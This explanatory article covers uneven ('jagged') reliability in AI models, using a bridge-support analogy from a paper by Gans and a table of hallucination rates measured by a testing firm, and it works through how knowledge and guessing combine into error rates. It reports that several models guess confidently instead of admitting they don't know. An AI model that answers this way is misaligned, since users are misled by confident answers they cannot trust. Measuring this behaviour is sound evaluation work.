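*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains how scale can make a model more useful without making it evenly reliable. Gans compares a model's knowledge to the supports of a bridge. Answers are safe near a support and risky in the middle of a long gap. Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average gap is 5 meters, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the distance on the long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 meters. Someone who tolerates a weighted average of at most 6 meters will refuse to cross, even though the simple average is below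 that limit.

Doubling the number of supports shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 meters. The average gap under a person's feet falls to 3.4 meters, so the cautious user now crosses. But 80 percent of the distance is still over the longer gaps, where failures remain surprising. A developer could also help without more compute by marking the gaps, as Diallo wants when asking for models that say "I don't know." Users could then rely on the model where it is strong and avoid it elsewhere.

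Current models differ greatly in how well they do this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and measures how often they guess when they can't answer correctly, which it calls the hallucination rate. It published these rates in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate |
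|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Astra ranked second overall on the firm's general index in November but guesses far more often than either Gemini model. Evidently, a more capable model doesn't necessarily guess less. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, because the models come from different companies with different training methods.

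The 59 percent rate also leaves out the questions that Astra answers correctly, so the share of all its responses that are wrong is lower. If a model knows the answers to 80 percent of the questions and guesses on 59 percent of the rest, about 12 percent of its responses are wrong. If it knows only half the answers, about 30 percent are wrong. More knowledge therefore reduces errors even if the model guesses as readily as before. This may be partly why Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the model's remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations."

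But a model that often guesses when it doesn't know the answer has to know much more to keep its errors down. A model that knows half the answers and guesses on 11 percent of the rest, a hallucination rate of 11 percent, is wrong 5.5 percent of the time. A model with a hallucination rate of 59 percent would have to know about 91 percent of the answers to be wrong as rarely.
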